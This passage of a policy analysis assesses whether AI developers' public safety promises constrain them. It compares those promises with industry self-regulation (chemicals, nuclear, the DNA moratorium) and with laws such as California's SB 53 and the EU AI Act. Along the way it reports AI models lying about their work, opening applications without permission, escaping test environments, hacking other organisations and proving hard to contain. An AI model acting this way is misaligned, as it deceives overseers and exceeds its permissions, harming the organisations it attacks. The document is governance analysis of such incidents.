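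No public promise clearly required OpenAI to withhold the product. Under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI must show that its safeguards can withstand a highly capable model's tendency to deceive, but it has never published a level of deception above which it will not release a model. Outsiders therefore don't know what level OpenAI applied, or whether it would have changed that level for a more valuable model. Customers also have their own reasons to avoid an assistant that lies about its work and opens applications without permission, so a company with no interest in superintelligence might well have withheld the same product.

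### The Mythos restrictions

Anthropic's restriction on its Mythos models, imposed because of their hacking abilities, has lasted longest. It began with Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 and continues in a narrower form. In November, Anthropic released one model under two names. Anyone can use Claude Fable 5.2, which has strong safeguards for hacking and biology, while organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research must apply to use Claude Mythos 5.2.

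The Responsible Scaling Policy did not require Anthropic to withhold the model from the general public. The policy has no threshold for hacking. Its four thresholds concern known chemical and biological weapons, new ones, sabotage by misaligned AI, and automated research. Anthropic gave up sales to the general public for months, but it could still charge its partners and use the model itself. It has not said how much the lost sales would have been worth.

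### How much did the promises cause?

The table sets out, for each case of restraint, whether an earlier public text called for it and what else might explain it.

| Restraint | How long | Earlier public commitment | Other possible reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's first pause | Two weeks for some training; longer for the largest run | Halt at the Critical level, partly followed | An attack on another company; staff concern |
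| Anthropic's pause | Several weeks | None that required it | Unauthorised actions on live systems |
| OpenAI's second pause | Up to eleven days | Safeguards during development of Critical models | A repeat failure; government websites affected |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | Never released; successor in November | No published limit on deception | A model that customers might not trust |
| Mythos restrictions | Since April, narrower by November | None on hacking | Liability; publicity; government pressure |

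Fear of liability could explain much of this. A developer whose agents enter other organisations' systems may face lawsuits and investigations, and would have reason to switch the agents off even if it had never published a safety policy. OpenAI eventually notified more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity. It took its first steps immediately after the Hugging Face incident, more than two weeks before it made its finding about Astra, so the threshold can't have been the original reason for that pause.

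Staff pressure was rising at the same time. *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (Axios, 2026) quotes a source as saying there was "a lot of real concern internally right now from researchers". More than a thousand employees across the industry also signed the July letter on pacing while some of this training was suspended. Outsiders cannot tell how much each influence contributed.

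Written promises do seem to have changed what developers did in two cases. After OpenAI decided that Astra might be at the Critical level, it began monitoring every use of the model with tools, which it had previously required only for training and testing. It also kept much of Astra's research suspended until it could meet stricter security rules. Astra had nothing to do with the Hugging Face attack, so the threshold is the most natural explanation for these steps. Anthropic reports that it developed better filters for blocking dangerous requests because its old policy required them before it could release stronger models. This is the company's own account, but it comes from the announcement explaining why much of the policy had failed, so Anthropic had little need to exaggerate this part.

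In both instances, the promise made the company do specific safety work sooner, and that work let it carry on. Neither promise kept a company from building something it wanted to build. Anthropic has held back more since it dropped the pause promise than it did while the promise was in force, with its summer pause and then its six-week delay in November. This suggests that what Anthropic's leaders feared at the time mattered more than what they had written in 2023. It doesn't show that the promise was useless, because the models had become more dangerous in the meantime.

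### What weakening a promise cost

Even PC Gamer, a video game magazine, reported that Anthropic had abandoned its central safety promise, but the harm to the company seems to have been slight. Axios reported that by August both Anthropic and OpenAI were preparing to sell shares to the public. Anthropic filed to do so on 26 October, eight months after version 3 appeared. Most customers and investors had probably never relied on the pause promise. If they had cared greatly about it, the company would have had trouble getting that far.

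Investors may not be able to enforce a safety promise. According to Fortune, Anthropic's filing leaves public shareholders with almost no control. This could help the company keep an expensive promise, since shareholders would find it hard to make it restart a halted project. But the founders and the trust could also abandon a promise without asking shareholders.

Employees have been more willing to punish their companies. The researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter reported a surge of public attention to the risks of AI. Digital Market Reports said that by early October David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also left, calling the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening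 its controls and that it slows down when necessary. On 8 October Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern AI research, urged safety-minded staff to leave the frontier developers.

A resignation is believable because the person gives up a well-paid and interesting job. Robinson's is especially so because few people knew better how OpenAI's public accounts of its safety compared with its practice. But neither man resigned only over a change in a written policy, and each could resign only once. After leaving, they could no longer object to decisions from inside or refuse to carry them out. If the most worried people follow Bengio's advice, the companies will lose skilled workers and the employees most likely to hold them to a red line. Staff would have more influence if they threatened to leave together and stayed if the company kept its word, but that takes organisation and would be hard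 to sustain in a company that can hire replacements.

On 24 November Axios reported, in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*, that many people still working at the two companies no longer thought the strongest internal models could be released safely. Both companies had models far more powerful than their public ones, and these had been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders thought the problems could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. Staff were also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only.

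OpenAI responded that its new safety requirements could slow releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that it might slow down or hold back. Anthropic's answer is more relevant to superintelligence because, if a model is hard to contain in tests, the company could lose control of it internally even if it withholds the model from customers to prevent public misuse. Both companies said only what they could or might do. Neither named a result in those tests that would make it stop training, which is what the more worried employees were asking about.

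### Can a company rewrite its limit and still be bound by it?

OpenAI has called its Preparedness Framework a "living document" since the first version (OpenAI, 2023), and Anthropic uses the same words for its own policy. Developers have good reason to want to revise their limits. In 2023 they were writing rules for systems that nobody had built, when language models were, in Anthropic's words, "essentially chat interfaces", so some thresholds were bound to be wrong. A company that kept to a mistaken threshold might waste months on a harmless model while a less careful rival took the lead, and with it the best researchers and the most influence over governments. Critics reply that a limit doesn't constrain a company that can rewrite it whenever it becomes inconvenient.

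A rough calculation shows what the disagreement depends on. Let r be the chance that an early limit turns out to be needless, and c the cost of keeping it anyway. If the limit is needed, crossing it would do harm h. A company that can revise its limits will drop the needless ones, but will also drop a needed one with some probability t, because it is tempted or mistaken. And k is the chance that a rival would cause the same harm regardless. Leaving out costs that are the same either way, a fixed limit has an expected cost of r × c, and a revisable one has an expected cost of

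(1 − r) × t × (1 − k) × h.

With the invented values r = 0.5, c = 2, h = 50 and t = 0.1, the fixed limit leads to a loss of 1. If no rival would cause the harm (k = 0), the revisable limit leads to a loss of 2.5, so the fixed limit is better. If a rival would cause the harm anyway four times out of five (k = 0.8), the revisable limit's loss falls to 0.5, which makes it better. But if competition also makes the company much more willing to drop a limit that is needed, raising t to 0.5, that loss returns to 2.5.

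Developers who defend revision argue that r and k are high, while their critics argue that t is. The evidence supports both to some extent. Anthropic's trouble with its biological tests suggests that early thresholds were often unclear, though a company can respond to that by taking more care, as Anthropic did in 2025. The record on t is worse. Most of the framework changes Zhu traced weakened or removed a commitment, whereas revisions that only corrected bad guesses should have made the rules sometimes stricter and sometimes looser. Some of the deleted rules may have been pointless, but it is hard to believe that nearly all the early mistakes erred toward too much caution.

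For a limit on superintelligence, h is so large that even a small t would matter, unless k is close to 1. If k is that high, a single company's promise can do little good whether or not the company can revise it, and the argument for flexibility instead supports limits that bind everyone. Anthropic roughly accepts this conclusion. It writes in its policy that the best way to carry out its recommendations is probably for third parties to govern all the relevant developers and decide which safety arguments are adequate.

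Until then, a company could lower t without freezing its policy by making limits slower and harder to weaken than to strengthen. Anthropic's chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy propose changes, and the board approves them "in consultation with" the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic does not have to publish the new text before the day it takes effect. It could instead give six months' notice before loosening any limit, require the trust's consent, and apply the old limit to every model already in training. It could still correct a bad guess, but it could no longer remove a limit just as one of its models was about to reach it.

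## What does self-regulation in other industries show?

Companies in other industries have made voluntary safety promises for decades, and some industries have enough data for researchers to compare companies that promised with companies that didn't. Their records give some idea of when a promise changes what a company does, although none of these industries was asked to give up anything like superintelligence.

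### The chemical industry's code

In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Polls showed that most Americans didn't distinguish one chemical company from another, and the share with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. The industry's American trade association responded with Responsible Care, a code of more than 100 management practices, and required all of its roughly 180 members to adopt it.

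Under the code, a company had to work on reducing its waste, but it chose its own target and graded its own progress each year. Its chief executive signed the result. The association could expel a member that persistently ignored the code, but it never did in the programme's first decade. One of its board members called this approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist".

King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), tested whether the code reduced pollution. They used a federal register in which factories must report their toxic emissions, covering 3,606 facilities and about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared each facility with others of similar size in the same line of business. Members started out dirtier than their peers and improved more slowly than non-members. The difference in improvement was no longer statistically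 significant once King and Lenox allowed for fixed differences between firms, so they were cautious about saying that the code did harm, but they found no sign that it helped. Emissions across the whole industry nearly halved over the same period, so a member could truthfully report great progress even if the code had no effect.

As with the White House commitments, the companies that joined may have already differed from the rest. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, dealt with this by looking for factors that made a firm more likely to join but had no direct effect on the plant being studied. An earlier draft, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, gives the example of local pressure on a Dow plant in New Jersey, which might make Dow more likely to join but wouldn't directly change emissions from a Dow plant in Louisiana. The published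 paper covered 3,278 plants between 1988 and 2001 and found that members' plants produced 15.9% more toxicity-weighted pollution than equivalent plants outside the programme. The draft, which used fewer plants, found no average effect on pollution per employee, so the lack of benefit is better established than the size of the harm.

King and Lenox suggest that a promise could make matters worse, because membership in a self-regulation program can work as a "smoke screen" that makes clean and dirty firms look alike and so reduces outside pressure on the dirty ones.

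The programme did much better on accidents. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) estimates that joining prevented about three accidents a year per 100 plants, a fall of 69%. A second method put the reduction at only 0.66 accidents per 100 plants, which would still avert losses of $180 million a year. The most likely reason for the difference between accidents and emissions is that an explosion is visible at once and expensive for the plant's owner, while extra emissions appear later in a register and mostly harm other people.

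### What outside certification added

Critics had long said that Responsible Care needed independent checks. In 1992 campaigners phoned 192 members' facilities with nine questions about their safety and environmental policies, which the programme required them to make public. *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2014) reports that 58% responded, and only 17% of those answered every question. The association introduced reviews by other companies in 1996, but when the campaigners repeated the survey in 1998, only a quarter of the facilities were willing and able to share the information. In 2002 the association approved certification by outsiders, which it required of all members from 2005.

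Certification made no measurable difference. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) compared members' plants with others, 821 in all, before and after the change and found no discernible average effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) found no significant effect on accidents at 1,136 facilities. Andrew King had been more hopeful in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, where he wrote that the association had responded constructively to his research and that its reforms seemed to be working. But the later studies cover more years and test certification directly.

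The certifiers examined management practices, and a company can run a well-documented system without polluting less. Firms also already had their own reasons to prevent accidents, which may have left little room for certification to reduce them further. The first explanation is a concern for the audits that the White House Accord requires, because those auditors will also assess companies' internal controls.

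### Nuclear operators after Three Mile Island

In 1979 a reactor at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Within the year, American nuclear utilities had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect one another. The political scientist Joseph Rees wrote the main account of what followed, *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), and considers it a surprising success. His title refers to the utilities' position after the accident, when a disaster at any plant could have ended the whole industry.

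The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling studied INPO in 2010 as a possible model for oil companies. It reported that about 20 inspectors, some permanent staff and others on loan from other utilities, visited each of the country's 66 nuclear sites every two years. Each inspection took five or six weeks, including two on site, and ended with a grade from 1 (best) to 5. Once a year, INPO's president met privately with the chief executives of all 26 utilities and revealed every site's grade. An executive whose plant got a 4 had to explain it on the spot, and a 5 meant a shutdown.

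The industry's mutual insurer, which covers damage to the plants themselves, also charged less for sites with top grades. It would probably have dropped any utility that left INPO, but none ever left.

At Peach Bottom, another Pennsylvania plant, INPO's expert criticism embarrassed the utility, but only the government could close the plant. From late 1984, INPO's inspectors reported serious problems there, including workers asleep on the job. The utility's response didn't satisfy INPO, and the federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission eventually ordered the plant to shut. When the utility proposed a plan for restarting, an INPO panel condemned the plan, and several top executives lost their jobs.

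Federal law also makes operators share the cost of an accident that harms the public. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* (2025), once damages exceed the $500 million of private insurance at the site, every operator must pay up to about $158 million for each reactor it runs. A company with ten reactors could owe nearly $1.6 billion for an accident at another company's plant. But this arrangement dates from 1975, and Rees found that before Three Mile Island each utility still behaved like an "island unto itself". Shared liability evidently wasn't enough to make the utilities watch one another until an accident frightened them.

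After INPO's founding, emergency shutdowns became much rarer and the rate of radiation accidents fell to about a sixth of its 1980s level. The oil spill commission partly credits INPO. Nobody can say how much INPO contributed, because every American operator joined, leaving no comparison group, and federal regulation continued alongside it. The evidence on INPO is more favourable than the evidence on Responsible Care, but its design is weaker. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, has complained that some inspections lacked rigour and that INPO depends on the industry for funding.

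### A statement of corporate purpose

In August 2019, 181 chief executives signed a statement by the Business Roundtable, an association of large American companies, committing to "deliver value" to customers, workers, suppliers and communities as well as shareholders. Like an AI developer's vision statement, it has no numerical target, deadline or inspector.

The legal scholars Lucian Bebchuk and Roberto Tallarita asked the companies who had approved the decision to sign. In *The Illusory Promise of Stakeholder Governance* (2020), they report that 48 replied and that only one said its board had done so. Boards normally approve major changes, so the executives probably didn't think they were making one. For *Will Corporations Deliver Value to All Stakeholders?* (2022), they reviewed governance documents from more than 100 signatories, covering the two years after they signed. Most of the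 companies still had guidelines that put shareholders first. When shareholders asked companies how they would carry out the statement, most of those companies replied that it required no changes.

In *Do Socially Responsible Firms Walk the Talk?* (2021), Aneesh Raghunandan and Shivaram Rajgopal found that signatories broke environmental and labour rules more often than other firms in their industries, and spent more on lobbying. This undermines the argument that signatories had nothing to change because they already treated their workers and suppliers well, though it is better evidence about which firms sign than about what signing does. It also fits King and Lenox's finding that firms with more to hide may have more to gain from joining.

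### The scientists who stopped

Biology provides the one case in which people promised to stop doing something altogether. In July 1974 Paul Berg and ten other scientists published a letter asking researchers everywhere to put off certain experiments with recombinant DNA, genetic material joined from different organisms. They worried that the experiments could give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics, or genes from viruses that cause cancer in animals. No accident had happened and no law required a halt, but by Berg's later account all researchers observed it.

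The halt lasted about seven months. In February 1975 about 140 people, mostly scientists, met at Asilomar in California. They agreed that most of the work could resume under precautions matched to the risk, but that the most dangerous experiments should wait. In June 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, turned these ideas into rules for anyone using its money. A laboratory that broke them could lose its grants. Private companies were asked to comply but did not have to.

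Few people had money at stake in 1974, when most of the researchers worked at universities on public grants and no company was selling anything made with the technique. But Stanford applied for a patent on the basic method during the moratorium, and one of the inventors, Herbert Boyer, co-founded the biotechnology company Genentech in 1976. Nicholas Wade reported in *Recombinant DNA: NIH Rules Broken in Insulin Gene Project* (1977) that a team at the University of California, San Francisco, racing a group at Harvard to copy the gene for insulin, had used a piece of bacterial DNA that the NIH had not yet certified. The team destroyed the material and repeated the work with an approved version, but the breach came within a year of the rules and in the project with the most obvious commercial value.

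Berg himself doubted that the moratorium would be easy to repeat. He wrote in *Nature* in 2008 that scientists at public institutions had been free to speak their minds, but many scientists now worked for companies that put commercial considerations first.

### Which conditions hold for frontier AI?

King's list of what makes self-regulation work is direct penalties, impartial checking and a forum for revising the rules. The four cases suggest a slightly longer list, which the table compares with frontier AI as it stood in early December 2026.

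| Condition | Chemicals, before certification | Nuclear operators | Business Roundtable | DNA moratorium | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few members | No, about 180 firms | Yes, 26 utilities in 2010 | No, 181 signatories | Fairly few laboratories | Yes |
| Visible breaches | Accidents yes, emissions less so | Yes, to inspectors and peers | No | Partly, through published research | Incidents sometimes, internal models rarely |
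| Shared loss from one member's accident | Reputation | Reputation and money | Little | Public trust in research | Reputation |
| Exclusion or penalties | Never used | Dearer insurance, lost jobs | None | Loss of grants from 1976 | None within the industry |
| Credible threat of law | In the background | A regulator that could close plants | Weak | Growing | Growing |
| Gain from defecting | Lower costs | Lower costs | Lower costs | Scientific credit, later patents | Possibly control of the market |

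Frontier AI's main advantage for self-regulation is that it has only a handful of companies, which can watch one another in a way that 180 companies cannot. But one developer outside an agreement could build the system the others had agreed not to build, whereas a chemical company outside Responsible Care couldn't undo what the members achieved.

Some AI failures are more visible to outsiders than others. When an AI agent breaks into another company's computers, somebody outside usually notices and the developer suffers for it, as with a chemical explosion. A model trained beyond an agreed limit and kept in-house is harder to detect, like an unreported emission. If the findings from the chemical industry carry over to AI, voluntary promises should do more to prevent incidents than to keep developers below a capability limit. Researchers could judge Responsible Care only because the law required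 every sizeable factory to report its emissions, and no public register lists the capabilities of AI companies' internal models.

AI companies share a reputation. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, warns that an AI equivalent of Three Mile Island would damage all of them. But King and Lenox point out that a trade association can protect a shared reputation by influencing public opinion instead of fixing the underlying problem. Unlike fishermen, who lose their own catch when they overfish, a chemical company that pollutes suffers only if people hear about it and care.

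AI falls furthest behind the nuclear model on penalties. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* notes that when Anthropic revised its safety policy in May 2025, no outside body could object or impose consequences. *Beyond Training* (2026), which compares four ways of governing AI systems in use, rates industry self-regulation the weakest, partly because some methods of proving compliance mean little without a trusted outside certifier. Trout proposes that governments fill this gap by requiring the leading developers to insure against catastrophes, preferably through a mutual company that they own together, as the nuclear utilities do. Each developer would then have a financial reason to inspect the others. Trout works for an AI insurance company, so he has an interest in the idea, but he admits that such an insurer probably won't form unless the law requires it.

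Peer inspection would also be harder to arrange among AI developers. INPO could borrow engineers from one utility to examine another because the plants used a small number of well-known designs. An engineer from OpenAI who spent five weeks inside Anthropic would learn things that could help OpenAI go faster. Embedded evaluators from outside the industry avoid this problem, but there are few of them. METR's team at Anthropic has six people, while INPO had about 400 staff and a $99 million budget in 2010 and paid salaries that matched the industry's.

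The threat of law mattered even where companies mostly policed themselves. The oil spill commission found that from 2004 to 2009, the offshore death rate per hour worked was more than four times as high in American waters as in European waters, although many of the same companies operated in both. It attributed the difference to regulation and safety culture, and concluded that self-policing can supplement government oversight but can't replace it. The government has now restricted particular AI models, but it has no standing power over training like the nuclear regulator's power over plants.

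### The size of the prize

*Catastrophic Liability* (2025) calls nuclear power the most direct parallel to frontier AI, because both could cause harm too large for ordinary compensation. The possible accidents are comparable, but the companies have very different reasons to cheat. A utility that skimped on maintenance saved some money but couldn't use it to take over the national electricity market, because, as King and Lenox observe, government regulation limited competition between nuclear operators. An AI developer that secretly continues development while its rivals hold back might win most of the market for intellectual work.

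Holding back is sometimes even profitable. King describes fishermen at Port Lincoln in Australia who agreed to catch fewer lobsters and ended up earning more, because the lobsters they left behind bred. An AI developer that delays gets no similar benefit later, unless the delay prevents a disaster that would have ruined it too.

The condition for keeping a promise is q(L + F) ≥ g. The utilities had little to gain by breaking theirs (a small g) and much to lose (a large L + F), and their arrangement seems to have worked. The chemical companies also had a small g, just the cost of cleaner production, but their promise didn't reduce pollution because they lost almost nothing by ignoring it. The biologists kept their promise while g was small, but one team broke the rules once it had a chance to obtain a valuable gene. None of the four cases shows a voluntary promise holding when g is very large.

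The nuclear industry also had a chance to learn from a serious accident, which AI developers may not get. Three Mile Island frightened every utility, but the reactor building contained most of the damage, and the industry survived and reformed itself. Developers may get similar warnings from today's models, and the attack on Hugging Face was arguably one. But the first serious loss of control over a superintelligence could be irreversible, so the penalties would have to be in place before the kind of accident that usually persuades an industry to accept them. The biologists did act before any accident, but they gave up only a few months of experiments.

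Chemical companies and utilities promised only to run their plants more safely, and they kept selling chemicals and electricity. The nuclear model therefore best fits promises that AI developers can keep while still selling their products, such as promises to secure model weights, contain agents and report incidents. A limit on superintelligence is more like an order to leave a finished reactor switched off while a competitor starts up its own. INPO never had to persuade a utility to do that, and it needed the government's help to get Peach Bottom closed.

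## How do public promises compare with binding rules?

A binding rule is an obligation that a court or public authority can enforce against a developer. Nobody can enforce an ordinary public promise, and the company can change it at will, though it loses some trust if it breaks it. Other arrangements fall between the two. A company can write a promise into its ownership structure, make it to a state official, or publish it under a law that penalises companies for ignoring their own policies. These arrangements differ in who can change the obligation, who can enforce it, what the developer loses by breaching it, and whether it limits what AI can do or only requires disclosure.

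### Company structure

Anthropic's October 2026 filing to sell shares shows how far a company can bind itself without an outside authority. According to Fortune's account, the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority of the board, and its trustees may not directly hold company stock. The seven co-founders hold, through a company they own, a single share that carries 50.1% of the vote on almost everything else. Each has pledged to give away 80% of their equity, which they can do without losing that vote.

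This structure would help Anthropic resist investors who wanted to restart a halted training run, because the trust could replace directors who gave in. The trust would also outlast any chief executive. The founders' control is less durable, since it ends after 90 days with fewer than three of them in the holding company.

But the structure determines only who decides. It doesn't oblige the trust to stop any particular model, and the trust's power has no end date but can be amended. The trust already existed when Anthropic dropped its promise to pause. Outsiders have little say either. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh a stated public purpose against profit, but under Delaware law only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue them if they don't.

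OpenAI, which began as a nonprofit, made promises to the attorneys general of Delaware and California in October 2025 so that they would not oppose its plan to turn its business into a public benefit corporation. It agreed that the nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, would keep the power to appoint and remove the company's directors. On safety and security, those directors must consider only the company's mission, not shareholders' returns. The Foundation's safety committee can halt a model's release, and OpenAI must notify the attorneys general before it makes significant changes to its governance.

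These commitments are firmer than a blog post because OpenAI got something in return, and the officials who received them can go to court. The committee's power to halt a release would be less useful if OpenAI kept a superintelligence for its own research. The directors' duty to put the mission first would still apply, but they would have to decide for themselves what the mission required.

Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and now owns a rival, has sued as a former donor to enforce OpenAI's founding promises. In March 2025 a federal judge refused to halt OpenAI's restructuring while his case continued, because it was uncertain whether the founders' emails and statements had created a binding trust. A member of the public who has read a vision statement has a much weaker claim than Musk, who gave tens of millions of dollars and still can't easily show that he was promised something enforceable.

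### Laws against misleading statements

American law has long penalised companies for misleading their customers and investors. The Federal Trade Commission can act against claims that are likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices, and the states have similar laws. These laws work best on statements about the present, such as a company's claim that it monitors every test run, which can be checked against what the company does. If a company says it would stop if it came to believe that safe AI was impossible, the statement is false only if the company doesn't mean it when it says it, so a company that sincerely changes its mind later has not lied.

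California is now testing how far older state laws against unfair competition and public nuisance reach. On 16 November 2026 its attorney general, Rob Bonta, used them to sue OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. He wants a judge to order changes to the company's practices and make it give up any profits from them (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested experimental models under strict control, but missed signs for weeks that agents were escaping and failed to follow its own internal policies.

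OpenAI replied that the suit singled it out over a problem every major AI lab has identified, and that it had published detailed technical reports and strengthened its safeguards since the attack. No court has ruled on the claims. If Bonta wins, a developer's public account of its safety practices will carry legal risk even where no AI law applies. But the case concerns what OpenAI said it was already doing, so a win would do little to make a promise about future superintelligence enforceable.

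The suit has already shown that a public authority, unlike a watchdog group, can demand documents. According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The suit also shows the limits of that power. Johnson (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*, quotes the state's allegation that OpenAI answered subpoenas with "self-serving blog posts", a small amount of public information and a few dozen redacted messages.

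Other states have sued OpenAI over more ordinary harms. Florida's Attorney General accuses the company of violating the state's law on deceptive and unfair trade practices by misrepresenting ChatGPT's dangers to users, including children. Boone reports that at least eight states had brought cases about the chatbot by November. These cases may make companies more careful about what they say, but none concerns a limit on capability.

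Federal securities law protects investors by forbidding untrue statements of material fact. A company that sells shares to the public for the first time is liable for material errors in its registration documents, even innocent ones. A safety claim in those documents is therefore riskier for the company than the same claim in an essay. But courts usually treat broad statements of values as aspirations that investors should not rely on. Partly for this reason, a federal appeals court in 2017 rejected a suit that Hewlett-Packard shareholders brought after the chief executive broke the company's published code of ethics.

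Securities law is also poorly suited to enforcing these promises, because shareholders recover only what they lost when the share price fell. If a company crossed a red line and its shares rose because it now had a more capable model, shareholders would have nothing to recover, however great the danger to everyone else.

### Laws that hold companies to their own policies

California's SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, goes further by requiring a company to follow its own policy, whether or not the company intended to when writing it. The law applies mainly to developers with annual revenue of at least $500 million. Each must "write, implement, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework for its frontier models, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. The developer must describe how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. It also may not make materially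 false or misleading statements about those risks or its compliance with the framework, according to the law firm ZwillGen. An analysis for the California Legislature says a company can also be fined for failing to follow its own framework.

The law covers some models that are never released. Developers must send summaries of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models to the state's Office of Emergency Services, which keeps them confidential. Officials would therefore learn something about a superintelligence used only in-house, even if the public did not.

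A company can still change its framework. PolicyRisk, which summarises legislation, says the company must publish any material change within 30 days, with a short reason. SB 53 therefore makes it illegal to break a promise but not to withdraw one, so a developer that finds a threshold inconvenient can rewrite it first and then go ahead.

Under SB 53, only the attorney general can sue for penalties, which go up to $1 million per violation. A company with annual revenue of $500 million, the smallest to which the main duties apply, takes in about $1.4 million a day, so the maximum penalty for one violation is less than a day's revenue. In the condition for keeping a promise, q(L + F) ≥ g, SB 53 probably strengthens detection (q) more than the legal penalty (F).

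The first public complaint under the law came within six weeks. The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had broken its own framework when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, in February 2026. OpenAI had rated the model's hacking abilities "High". The group read the framework as requiring safeguards against a misaligned model at that rating, which OpenAI had not put in place. OpenAI said the wording was ambiguous and read the requirement as covering only models that could also work autonomously for long periods.

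The group replied that OpenAI should have clarified its rules before it released the model (Fortune, 2026). Its founder, Tyler Johnston, called the alleged breach "especially embarrassing" because the law requires only that a company adopt a plan of its choice and be honest about it. The attorney general's office said it was committed to enforcing the state's laws. According to White's *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills*, the office was still monitoring compliance with SB 53 in December.

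The dispute would have been easier to settle if someone other than OpenAI had written the rule. When a company drafts its own obligations, it can later argue for the reading that suits it, and a court may find that reading reasonable. SB 53 also exempts company statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances.

New York's RAISE Act takes a similar approach. The version the legislature passed in 2025 required the largest developers to write safety protocols for severe risks such as help with biological weapons, according to the New York State Senate's *Sen. Gounardes and AM Bores*. It would also have barred a developer from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 after negotiating changes that brought it closer to California's law. Developers will have to report serious incidents within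 72 hours and will face penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, so there is no enforcement record yet.

### The incentive to promise less

A law like SB 53 can discourage the promises it enforces. The more a developer promises, the more the state can sue over, so a cautious lawyer will advise the developer to promise less or use vaguer words.

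Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company gains trust worth 3 by making a strict promise. A careless company thinks there is a 30% chance that it will later want to break the promise, and a careful company puts the chance at 5%. If everyone would notice a breach and the company would lose trust worth 2, both companies benefit from making the promise, because their expected losses are only 0.6 and 0.1. The table adds a legal penalty.

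| Legal penalty for a breach | Expected cost, careless company | Expected cost, careful company | Who makes the promise (worth 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.6 | 0.1 | Both |
| 10 | 3.6 | 0.6 | Only the careful company |
| 100 | 30.6 | 5.1 | Neither |

With a moderate penalty for breaking promises, fewer companies make them, but the promises are more believable because a careless company would find them too expensive. A very large penalty also deters careful companies from making promises. A legislature that wants both strict promises and large penalties therefore has to set a minimum standard itself, so that companies can't escape liability by promising nothing.

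There is some evidence that companies keep their voluntary policies separate from the documents they publish to comply with the law. Anthropic published a separate compliance framework for SB 53 in December 2025 and described its Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary, and OpenAI issued its own document on legal requirements in May 2026. A company may separate the two simply because the law requires things that its policy doesn't cover, but it can also keep its more ambitious promises in the document that is harder to enforce. Lehane (2026), OpenAI's head of global affairs, writes in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* that the company's Preparedness Framework requires it to slow or stop work on systems it can't sufficiently safeguard. Whether California could fine OpenAI for failing to do so may depend on how much of that framework is included in what the company published under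 SB 53.

The timing of the weakened promises is weaker evidence. Anthropic dropped its pause promise less than eight weeks after SB 53 took effect, but it gave other, plausible reasons. OpenAI added its exception for rivals, and xAI deleted its thresholds, before California enacted the law. To measure the effect of enforceability, researchers could compare how often companies above and below the $500 million revenue line weakened their frameworks before and after January 2026.

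### The European Union's AI Act

The EU's AI Act avoids much of this problem because legislators wrote the duties. The law presumes that any general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses "systemic risk". Providers of models that pose this risk must test them, assess and reduce serious risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. A provider can show it complies by following a code of practice that experts drafted with the Commission in 2025. Meta refused to sign the code but has the same legal duties as the companies that signed.

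Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate models itself, restrict their sale in the EU, and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a large company, the maximum fine is about eleven days' revenue, which is much more than SB 53 allows but little compared with what the company might gain from reaching superintelligence first. Losing access to the European market would probably hurt the company more than the fine.

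According to Reuters, Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month. Both companies had disclosed that agents escaped test environments and hacked other systems. The Next Web reported in October that some lawyers think the law does not cover this kind of testing because of a research exemption.

Their argument has a basis in the text, because the Act does not apply to research, testing or development that takes place before a model goes on the market. But the exemption does not cover testing "in real world conditions", and an agent that breaks into another company's servers is plainly acting in the real world, even if its developer thought it was in a sealed environment. The Act also requires providers to address systemic risks that may come from a model's development as well as its use. The Commission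 can reasonably argue that this duty would mean little if it began only after development had ended.

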